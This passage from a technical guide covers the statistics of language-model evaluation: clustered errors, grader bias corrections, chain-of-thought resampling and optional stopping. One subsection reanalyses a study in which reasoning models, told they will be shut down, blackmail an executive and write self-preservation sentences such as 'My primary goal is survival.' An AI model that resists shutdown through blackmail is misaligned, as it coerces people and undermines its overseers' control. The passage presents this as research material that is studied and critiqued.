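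Researchers seem to rarely declare an equivalence margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, and none had a margin declared in advance. Even a successful equivalence test shows only that average accuracy is similar. Among 1,707 comparisons of original and compressed models, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those the two versions answered different questions correctly.

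## Errors that more completions do not reduce

The sample sizes so far assume that questions are independent, and that the prompt and the grader give the right score on average. If many questions come from the same source, a large sample can contain little information. If the prompt's wording or the grader shifts the average score, a larger sample does not correct the error.

### Design effect and effective sample size

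Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or several versions of one mathematics problem. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so another question about that passage adds less information than a question about a different passage.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same source. Suppose each source supplies m questions and a single score has variance σ². The average score for one source then has variance

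σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

because each score is correlated with the m − 1 others. Independent questions would give σ²/m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which has the same form as the earlier factor for pooled completions. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

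If 100 problems consist of ten versions of each of ten templates, and ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.66, and the effective sample size is about 13.1 independent problems. Writing 100 versions of each template would give 1,000 problems but raise the effective sample size only to about 13.5. However many versions are written, it cannot exceed 10/0.74, or about 13.5.

### Clustered standard errors

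Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. The method multiplies the deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same group, adds up these products, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. He calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

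| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to ordinary error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |

The last column follows from squaring the ratio. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is less precise than you would expect from its size because it has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has about three.

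### One hundred problems from ten templates

Clustered standard errors need many groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu tested the effect of drawing a fixed number of problems from fewer and fewer sources. Most of the data come from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school mathematics problems into templates and varies the names and numbers. Qiu sampled answers from a small mathematics model, then drew 1,000 evaluations for each design, each with 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty levels.

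| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in all four designs, while the true spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of clustered standard errors, helped a lot, but ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

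A researcher can get that information from other data. Qiu used templates made from 15 of the original problems as a pilot, which gave ρ = 0.74. The design effect then predicts a standard deviation √7.66, or 2.77, times as large with ten templates as with 100. On templates made from the other 85 problems, the measured ratio was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, so its score varied less from draw to draw than the formula predicts. Correcting for the limited supply raised the prediction to 3.49. Both 3.49 and 3.52 are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and errors in single predictions ranged from −13% to +16%.

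Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect restored its coverage for the concentrated designs to between 0.93 and 0.98. The correction failed for pass@16, where coverage was only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. The pilot was probably too small, since its estimates of ρ for pass@16 ranged from 0 to 0.61. A pilot with 24 original problems raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82 respectively, which is still too low. Qiu therefore advises researchers to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

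### Software repositories, and a misleading fit

Tasks from the same software repository are much less alike than versions of the same template. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.04. Even so, the standard deviation of a 40-task score was 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two repositories, compared with 7.1 points when all 40 were drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the whole benchmark, and choosing more tasks this way would not remove that bias.

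Planning requires no new completions here, because earlier results are public. From ten randomly chosen submissions, Qiu predicted that drawing the 40 tasks from two repositories would multiply the standard deviation by 1.27 compared with random selection. The median ratio for the other 119 submissions was 1.25, and predictions from only three submissions were nearly as good. These predictions are for a typical submission, and individual ratios varied, with the middle half running from 1.13 to 1.37. Spreading the tasks evenly over eight repositories gave a ratio of 0.96, slightly better than random selection.

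An accurate prediction doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variance. The problems in MATH-500 have no source labels, so Qiu grouped them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty and used 12 combinations in each evaluation. The formula predicted a ratio of 3.14, the measured ratio was 2.87, and the correction raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. But the extra variance came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels. With a fixed mix, ordinary intervals had a coverage of 0.99. Since the formula fits any grouping that explains variance, a researcher should fix the mix of subjects and difficulty before estimating ρ for the sources.

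### More versions of the same templates

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, translated 100 templates into 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each. For a model's score in one language, going from 5 versions per template to 10 reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 reduced it by 3%. With 20 versions, differences between templates made up 93% of the variance, so generating more versions would reduce the standard error by at most another 3.4%. The standard error was then 2.29 points, and halving it would take about 400 templates.

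The first few versions are still useful. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that 100 templates with 20 versions each give the same precision as 213 original problems. A researcher who only wants to rank models needs far fewer templates, since the ranking from ten had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all 100. These results apply to a generator that changes names, numbers and surface details. Versions that also changed the problem's structure would add more information.

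### Prompt wording

Most evaluations give the model the same instructions with every question. If other, equally reasonable wordings of those instructions would change the average score, the choice of wording adds an error common to all the questions. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the average score across reasonable wordings, and W the number of wordings in the evaluation. The variance of the score then has an extra term, σ_w²/W, which doesn't depend on n or K.

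Suppose σ_w is 2 points and the evaluator uses one wording. In the earlier example with evenly spread success rates, with 100 questions and ten completions each, an ordinary 95% interval covers the average over all wordings 90% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the interval is a tenth as wide and covers that average 24% of the time. If the claim concerns only the wording used, the standard error excludes wording variance, just as it excludes question variance for a fixed benchmark.

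*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared four prompt wordings on MMLU and found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many of its responses were cut off. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%, so the result depends heavily on which wordings count as equivalent.

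In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the text of benchmark questions. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant context, and had a model paraphrase the questions. Averaged over six benchmarks, the worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.6 points when extra characters surrounded the prompt. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

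Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in correctness to these changes for most open models, and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version once, so these shares are upper limits that may include completion variance. The shares also measure something different from Messing's 2.7%, because they reflect every question on which the answer changes between right and wrong, even when changes in opposite directions cancel in the average score. If an evaluator gives each question its own wording instead of using one wording for all of them, much of the remaining error becomes noise that shrinks as n grows.

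### How a grader shifts the measured rate

When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader can matter more than the wording. Messing had three models grade 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders' averages made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%. Using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by about half at nine times the cost. Using the same three graders with five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Three graders are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but *CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that the choice of grader matters. For all five models it tested, completion variance was smaller than the variance between graders.

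Running the same grader again with the same instructions can't detect how much its scores depend on the wording of those instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a grader whose scores never change between runs with the same instructions but do change when the instructions are reworded.

Let θ be the true rate of correct answers. The grader accepts a share f of the wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a share g of the correct ones (false negatives). The expected measured rate is then

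p = θ(1 − g) + (1 − θ)f

and the bias is

p − θ = (1 − θ)f − θg

The bias does not depend on n or K. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which f is 30% and g is 10%. A true rate of 50% then appears as 60%, and a true rate of 90% as 84%. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is 75%.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It rejected another 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which they rejected. Accuracy was therefore 62.1% by the grader's judgments and 72.0% by the humans'. With 10,000 answers, an ordinary confidence interval around the grader's figure would run from about 61% to 63%, which excludes the humans' figure.

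If the grader makes errors at the same rates for two models, the measured difference between them is 1 − f − g times the true difference. For the legal grader this factor is 0.82, so detecting a given true difference takes roughly 50% more questions. If the error rates differ between models, the grades can differ even when the models perform equally well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined one case in which uncorrected grades led to a false finding every time, while corrected grades did so in 3.7% of 300 runs.

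### How many answers to label by hand

To correct the bias, people label a random subsample of L answers that the model has also graded. One method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, estimates f and g from the labels and solves the formula above for θ:

θ̂ = (p̂ − f)/(1 − f − g)

For the legal grader, f is 3.2% and g is 15%, which turns 62.1% back into 72.0%.

Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the grader's average error in the labelled subsample from the measured rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance as

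p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)f + θg − (θ − p)²]/L

Here n is the number of answers with only a machine grade. Increasing n shrinks the first term, but only more hand labels shrink the second. If n is very large, the number of hand labels needed for a half-width of h is z²/h² times the expression in square brackets. A tuned version of the method gives less weight to a less reliable grader. The table shows how many labels each method needs for a margin of ±5 points.

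| Method | Legal grader, true rate 72% | Grader with f = 30% and g = 10%, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 310 | 385 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 231 | 641 |
| Prediction-powered | 165 | 292 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 133 | 241 |

A good grader saves more than half of the labelling. With a weak grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction takes more labels than ignoring the grader, and it becomes unstable when 1 − f − g is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Chen and colleagues prove that the prediction-powered estimate has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

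Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, provided f and g are the same in both. This makes it useful when the labels come from an earlier evaluation, but the main reason to choose it disappears when the labelled answers are a random subsample of the current ones. In the tests in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), intervals stayed valid even when all the graders failed on the same 8% of cases, because people checked randomly chosen answers.

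The labels should also come from different questions. If people label ten answers to each of 20 questions, and the grader tends to repeat the same mistake across the answers to a question, the design effect applies to the 200 labels as well. Human raters make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the corrected score then measures agreement with the raters instead of correctness, unless the researcher also knows the raters' error rates.

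### Grader errors and rare behaviour

False positives distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. If 0.1% of completions are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for this by adjusting the limit in a safety test. To show that the true rate is below α, the evaluator tests whether the measured rate is below f + (1 − f − g)α, where f is the grader's false positive rate and g is its false negative rate. With f = 1%, g = 10% and α = 0.1%, the adjusted limit is 1.09%. The test therefore has to distinguish 1.09% from the 1.00% that a perfectly safe model would get. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 152,000 labelled harmless completions.

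Checking every flagged completion by hand takes much less work. Among 10,000 completions, the grader would flag about 109, of which nine are really harmful. Checking these removes the false positives but can't find harmful completions that the grader missed. To put an upper limit on how many it missed, people would also have to label a random sample of the unflagged completions. If they label 300 and all are harmless, the evaluator can conclude only that fewer than 1% of the unflagged completions are harmful, and that limit is ten times the true overall rate in this example. A grader for rare behaviour should therefore flag too many completions rather than too few.

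## Resampling continuations inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. To find out which steps determine the answer, researchers cut a finished chain of thought (a trace) at some point, have the model write many new endings (continuations) from there, and count how often each final answer appears. The formula for a single rate applies at every cut, but a trace has more than a hundred places to cut, and researchers mostly want to find the few with large effects.

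### From a trace to an importance score

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this method to a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They took ten mathematics problems that the model solved in 25–75% of trial runs, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For a given sentence, the procedure is:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 continuations. Each begins with a replacement sentence, which may or may not resemble the original.
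2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and sample 100 continuations.
3. Calculate the share of each final answer in both groups.
4. Compare the two sets of shares using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

If P_j is the share of answer j before the sentence and Q_j its share afterwards, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_j P_j ln(P_j/Q_j)

It is zero if the shares are identical, and 0.087 if a sentence moves the model from an even split between two answers to a 70/30 split.

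The KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence makes a particular answer more or less likely. It can also rise because of shifts between answers that are not of interest, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They instead use the sentence's advantage, which is the share of continuations reaching one chosen answer when sampled from just after the sentence, minus the share when sampled from just before it. In one of their traces, the model writes twice, in almost the same words, that there may be an error. The advantage is zero the first time, but the second time the share reaching the final answer rises from about 52% to 94%.

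Interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately takes less compute than resampling, because each answer needs only a few tokens. However, this method doesn't capture the value of a sentence that starts a useful calculation. In one trace, the model first concludes that a hexadecimal number has 20 binary digits, then decides to check by converting it to decimal. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that decision, but forced answers don't, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

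### Cost and precision for a whole trace

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The continuations sampled after one sentence also serve as the continuations sampled before the next sentence, so a full analysis needs one set of 100 per sentence, or about 14,400 continuations per trace. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, the analysis generates about 30 million tokens per trace, or 600 million for 20 traces.

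At a rate of 50%, 100 continuations give a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of 7.1 points. For one sentence chosen in advance, the minimum detectable effect is therefore about 20 points.

Even if no sentence has any effect, the largest of the 144 differences is likely to be about 20 points, and a test at the 5% level would flag about seven sentences. To keep the chance of any false finding in the trace at 5%, the threshold has to rise from 14 points to about 25, which raises the minimum detectable effect to 31 points. These figures apply while continuations still reach different answers. Once nearly all of them agree, chance differences are much smaller.

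Neighbouring differences share a group of continuations, so a group that happens to have unusually many correct answers makes the sentence before it look helpful and the sentence after it look harmful. Even a tall spike is therefore weak evidence if it disappears at the next sentence. The largest observed effect also tends to be an overestimate. Researchers can correct this by sampling new continuations before and after the sentences they selected and reporting only the new estimates.

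### The filter for replacements that differ in meaning

If the replacement sentence means the same as the original, its continuation reveals little about what would have happened without the original. Bogdan and colleagues therefore convert both sentences into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculate their cosine similarity. Their main measure, counterfactual importance, uses only continuations whose replacement sentence has a similarity to the original below 0.8.

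That threshold is the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half the continuations pass on average. With 50 continuations from before the sentence and 100 from after it, the standard error of the difference rises from 7.1 to 8.7 points. If only ten pass, it is nearly 17 points, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates have high variance when fewer than about ten remain. If only one replacement in ten differs enough to pass, getting 100 usable continuations requires sampling about 1,000.

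The loss depends on the type of sentence. Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty often have different replacements, while sentences that carry out a calculation rarely do, because the preceding text almost determines them.

The filter can still be worthwhile. Suppose half the replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence, and the other half are similar and lead to the same answers as the original. An effect of 30 points measured against the different replacements is then 15 points measured against all of them. With the filter, the effect is 3.5 times its standard error, compared with 2.1 times without it.

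The two versions also estimate different effects. The filtered version estimates what would have happened if the model had written something else, while the unfiltered version estimates how much the sentence shifted the model's likely answers from what they were just before it. As Du and colleagues note, a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage, because a capable model would reach the same answer from any point before it.

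### Why KL divergence from counts is too high

A difference in rates can be positive or negative, so chance errors cancel out on average. KL divergence is never negative, so chance errors can only push it above zero. Suppose a sentence has no effect, and both groups come from the same distribution with true shares p_j. For small errors,

D ≈ ½ Σ_j (P̂_j − Q̂_j)²/p_j

where P̂_j and Q̂_j are the observed shares. With n₁ and n₂ continuations, the expected value of (P̂_j − Q̂_j)² is p_j(1 − p_j)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Dividing by p_j leaves 1 − p_j, and adding this up over c possible answers gives c − 1. The expected divergence is therefore

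(c − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 100 continuations in each group, a sentence with no effect scores 0.01 on average when there are two possible answers and 0.04 when there are five. If the filter leaves 50 continuations in the first group, the average score with five answers rises to 0.06. Averaging over many sentences makes this bias easier to see but doesn't reduce it.

Bogdan and colleagues found that planning and uncertainty sentences have higher counterfactual importance than calculations. The filter leaves the fewest continuations for calculations, so this part of the bias would raise the scores of calculations most and can't explain the finding. But the bias also depends on how many different answers are still possible at each point, which could raise scores more for either kind of sentence.

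Researchers can estimate the bias without sampling more answers. They pool the answers from both groups, divide them at random into groups of the original sizes, recalculate the divergence, and repeat this many times. The average is roughly the divergence to expect from a sentence with no effect.

The approximation fails when one outcome is nearly certain, because the rarer outcomes may not occur in the sample. If an answer appears in continuations sampled from before the sentence but in none sampled from after it, the KL divergence is infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. The table shows the expected divergence when the sentence has no effect, there are two possible outcomes, each group has 100 continuations, and 1 is added to each count.

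| True share of the more common outcome | Expected KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.009 |
| 99% | 0.005 |
| 99.5% | 0.003 |
| 99.9% | 0.0007 |

### The scores for self-preservation sentences

These details matter for a finding about blackmail in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). In the test scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

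Some traces contain self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival." If such a sentence is removed, the model may write something similar later, so Macar and colleagues also used a stricter filter that keeps only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere after the cut. Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003 on this measure, and Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences have a negligible influence on the decision.

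With 100 continuations per group, the approximation predicts a score of 0.01 for a sentence with no effect if there are two outcomes, and 0.05 if all six categories occur regularly. The reported scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are lower, possibly because blackmail was nearly certain at these points. The table shows that chance alone gives similar scores when the blackmail rate is between 99.5% and 99.9%. Heavy smoothing would also lower the scores. The paper reports neither the outcome rates at these points nor how it smoothed the counts, so readers can't tell whether the scores are above or below the noise.

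The scores are also harder to interpret without the rates. A divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a change of about 4 percentage points at a rate of 50%, but less than 1 point at 99%. If the model was already almost certain to blackmail, no single sentence could have raised the rate much. But sentences that formulate a plan scored higher, so the outcome was probably not fixed throughout the chain of thought.

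Another weakness of the stricter filter is that it selects continuations by text the model wrote after the cut. For example, a continuation in which the model soon accepts the shutdown may be less likely to mention survival again. The filtered group can then differ from the other group for reasons unrelated to the removed sentence.

Two other results support the same conclusion and don't rely on KL divergence. Self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Inserting such sentences into traces barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding, not definitive evidence, which seems right.

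### Many continuations of a few traces, or one each of many

A second experiment in *Thought Branches* instead spread its continuations over many traces. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, and tested each with four different names. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, and sampled only one continuation from the start of each sentence in a trace. They then grouped the trace sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning, and averaged the change in the "yes" rate over all sentences in a cluster.

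The blackmail design estimates the effect of one sentence in one trace, while the résumé design estimates the average effect of a kind of sentence over all the traces in which the model writes it. A kind of sentence that raises the "yes" rate by 20 points in half of those traces and lowers it by 20 points in the other half would have an average effect of zero.

The broad design is much more efficient for estimating that average. Suppose a kind of sentence occurs once in each trace, the answer rate is near 50%, and the sentence's true effect varies between traces with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 continuations on each side of the sentence in a single trace, the error is 7.1 points from the continuations and 10 from the choice of trace, or 12.2 in total. With one continuation on each side in each of 100 traces, the error from the continuations is the same, but the error from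 the choice of traces falls to 1 point, so the total is about 7.1.

The cost formula for questions and completions applies here, with traces in place of questions. Generating a new trace takes 4,208 tokens, while sampling one continuation from every sentence takes about 300,000, so the trace adds little to the total. With these variances, the best number of continuations per sentence is one. If the researcher needs only the cuts around one sentence in each trace, the best number is about seven.

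Even the broad design is not very precise. Sampling one continuation from before a sentence and one from after it gives a difference of 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 71 percentage points. If a cluster occurs once in each of the 2,000 traces for a résumé, its average effect has a standard error of 1.6 points. The largest effects that Macar and colleagues report for each résumé are mostly between 1 and 4 points in size.

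The effects of sentences with little content give a rough idea of the noise. "Okay, let's see." has one of the strongest effects for three résumés, changing the "yes" rate by −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 points. The effect of "The candidate is John Smith." ranges from −2.6 to +1.5 points across five résumés. "So maybe he's overqualified." raises the "yes" rate by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four résumés, although the paper names overqualification as one of the strongest reasons for a "no". Effects of one or two points for a single résumé are therefore hard to interpret.

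By contrast, sentences saying that the question is only whether to interview the candidate raised the "yes" rate for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. The agreement across résumés is better evidence than the estimate for any single résumé.

### Resampling at every token

A sentence can contain several points at which the text could have gone another way. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, look for "forking tokens", single tokens where picking a likely alternative would have led to a very different outcome. They take one answer and, at every token position, sample a batch of continuations starting with each sufficiently probable token. They then average the outcomes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

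This gives a distribution of final answers at every position. To find sudden shifts, they measure how far each distribution is from the one at the start of the text. They then compare a model of this series that has no abrupt change with models that have at least one, and accept a change if the evidence favours it by more than 9 to 1. On one trivia question, GPT-3.5 mostly named the correct actress until token 34, after which nearly all continuations named another. Some forking tokens were just punctuation marks.

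A separate analysis looks for alternative tokens that the model didn't pick. It flags an alternative if its distribution of outcomes is further than a fixed threshold from the original token's. Like KL divergence, this distance is never negative, so noise pushes it up. With 30 continuations per token and an outcome that occurs 50% of the time, two equivalent tokens would typically differ by about 13 percentage points. The threshold has to be well above that, since noise could exceed it in any of hundreds of comparisons in a long answer.

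Sampling at this level is expensive. A 200-token answer with two likely tokens at each position and 30 continuations per token takes 12,000 continuations.

### Borrowing data from neighbouring positions

Most sentences and tokens barely change the answer rates, so neighbouring positions often have nearly the same rates and researchers can pool their samples. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forking Fast* with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They sampled 200 continuations for each likely token from one model and 200 per sentence from the other. For two questions they sampled 1,000. When they divided these into separate subsets, the differences between subsets at the same position shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The jagged answer-rate curves from small samples therefore mostly reflect sampling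 noise rather than real changes at every word.

Their method finds abrupt changes in the series and smooths the data between them. At sentence level, smoothing improved accuracy as much as sampling 4.9 times as many continuations when there were five per sentence, 3.1 times as many when there were 30, but only 1.1 times as many when there were 100. A study with 100 continuations per sentence would gain little overall accuracy from smoothing.

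Smoothing also helps least at the largest forks, the positions that matter most, where it was slightly worse than the raw data. The method's 90% intervals covered only 48% to 64% of the observed data on the two questions used to develop it, so *Forking Fast* recommends using only the point estimates. An autonomous AI agent carried out the research and wrote the paper's first draft under human direction.

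Du and colleagues pool data for a different purpose, to decide which steps have an effect. They sampled 50 continuations per step, which gives a single comparison a minimum detectable effect of 28 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. To detect smaller changes, their method divides the trace into segments with constant rates and compares whole segments. A 25-step segment has 1,250 continuations. In simulations with a lasting change of 10 percentage points, the method found 96% of the changes when there were 25 steps on each side of the change, and 54% when there were ten.

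It counts a step as consequential only if the change is probably larger than 10 points and the data show that it occurs at exactly that step. For Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, about 1.8% of steps met both conditions. When so few steps are consequential, testing each one separately is unreliable. Suppose 18 of 1,000 steps change the rate by 31 points, the median change among the steps that passed, and the rest have no effect. Tests at the 5% level with 50 continuations would detect about 16 of the 18 but could also flag up to 49 of the others, so most of the flagged steps could be false positives.

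The assumption that segments are constant doesn't always hold. Du and colleagues found a trend within 11% to 15% of segments, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues found an example of gradual change. They took traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer that it didn't attribute to the hint. They copied longer and longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A search for sudden changes could miss such an effect or assign it to an arbitrary sentence, but comparing the beginning of the trace with the end would show it clearly.

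### Checking that the scores are reproducible

A split-half check randomly divides the continuations at each position into two halves, calculates scores from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. If r is that correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the reliability of scores from the full data. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this check to measurements of how irrelevant context affects individual benchmark questions, with 20 trials per condition. The average correlation between halves was 0.73 on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on HLE, another question-answering benchmark. The corresponding reliabilities are about 0.84 and 0.67.

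Scores for sentences may well be less reliable, because most sentences have little effect. If the true effects in a trace have a standard deviation of 5 points and the answer rate is near 50%, 100 continuations give a reliability of only 0.33. Du and colleagues split their continuations in half to find the best score that any prediction of their consequential steps could reach. Estimates from one half predicted the labels from the other half with a score of only 0.5 to 0.65 out of a perfect 1.

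Agreement between halves doesn't show that the scores are unbiased. If the filter leaves 10 continuations for some sentences and 90 for others, the bias in KL divergence will be higher for the sentences with 10 in both halves. The scores from the two halves will then correlate even if no sentence has any effect.

A same-prefix comparison can detect this. The researcher samples two groups from the same cut, applies the same filter and formula as in the real analysis, and records the scores. Since the groups differ only by chance, the scores show how much noise and bias to expect at that position. The largest of these scores across the trace can serve as a threshold for the real results, preferably after repeating the comparison several times.

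*Compared to What?* (2026) applied a similar check to changes in medical prompts, with ten samples per prompt. It also compared each change with a simple paraphrase. Some effects exceeded the sampling noise but were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Researchers can make the same comparison in a reasoning trace by replacing a sentence with a paraphrase. If this shifts the answers as much as changing the sentence's meaning does, the original effect may have come from the wording.

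Fixing the random seed does not replace these checks. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), two identical batches of requests, sent seconds apart with the same seeds, disagreed on 9–23% of the estimates for individual tokens. Common inference software can give slightly different results depending on how it groups requests. The errors seem to average out over many tokens and continuations, but they make an estimate from a single continuation per token unreliable. The paper recommends using software whose results don't depend on the grouping, and running at least one batch twice to measure the remaining noise.

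## What goes wrong when results decide the sample size

The sample sizes so far assume that the researcher chose them before seeing any results. Sticking to a planned size is hard with a language model, because another hundred completions may take only minutes. A researcher may stop as soon as a difference is significant, add completions only where a result looks interesting or disappointing, stop once the behavior of interest appears, or use pilot data to choose prompts and then include the same data in the result. These practices cause different errors, some of which are easy to correct.

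### Stopping when a result becomes significant

Suppose a researcher compares two prompts that are equally good. They sample 100 completions from each and stop if the difference is significant. Otherwise they add 100 more from each and test all the data again, up to 500 from each. Each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, but the researcher will report a difference if any of the five tests is significant.

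Five tests on separate data would find at least one false difference 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. The true figure is lower because each test includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated it in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), for normally distributed data and equally spaced tests:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
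|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The false positive rate rises more slowly as testing continues, but it never stops rising. A researcher who kept sampling and testing without limit would be certain to find a statistically significant difference eventually, even if no real difference existed.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn found similar rates by simulation in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). A researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition and tests after each additional one, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time. Even extending the sample once, from 20 to 30 observations per condition, only when the first test is not significant, raises the rate to 7.7%.

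Studies that stop early also exaggerate real effects, as other small studies do. With rates near 50%, a difference must be at least 14 points to be significant at the first test, after 100 completions per condition. A study that stops there will therefore report at least 14 points, however small the true difference is. With all 500 completions per condition, a difference of about 6 points would be significant.

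Looking at the data is harmless if the researcher samples the planned number anyway and reports only the final test. Stopping because the money has run out is also harmless if the results didn't influence the spending. Researchers who want to act on early results need the sequential methods in the next section.

### Topping up only some of the results

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on each of many prompts, and a researcher samples 50 completions per prompt. The researcher suspects bad luck when a prompt scores below 50%, so they sample 50 more completions for those prompts only and pool the two batches. The extra completions tend to pull the low scores back toward 50% but leave the high scores unchanged, so the average score is 51.4% instead of 50%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that average is only 0.2 percentage points, so an ordinary confidence interval would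 exclude the true value.

Replacing the disappointing batches with new ones, instead of adding to them, makes this worse. The average rises to 52.8%, because the new batches are unbiased but the lucky first batches remain. A researcher who did either for their own model but not for the baseline would give their model a lead even if the two were equally good.

Drawing more samples only for prompts with interesting results has the opposite effect. If a researcher resamples only the prompts that scored above 50%, the average falls to 48.6%. In a search for harmful behaviour, resampling only the prompts that produced a harmful answer corrects some overestimates but leaves the estimate for every other prompt at zero, so the estimated overall rate is too low.

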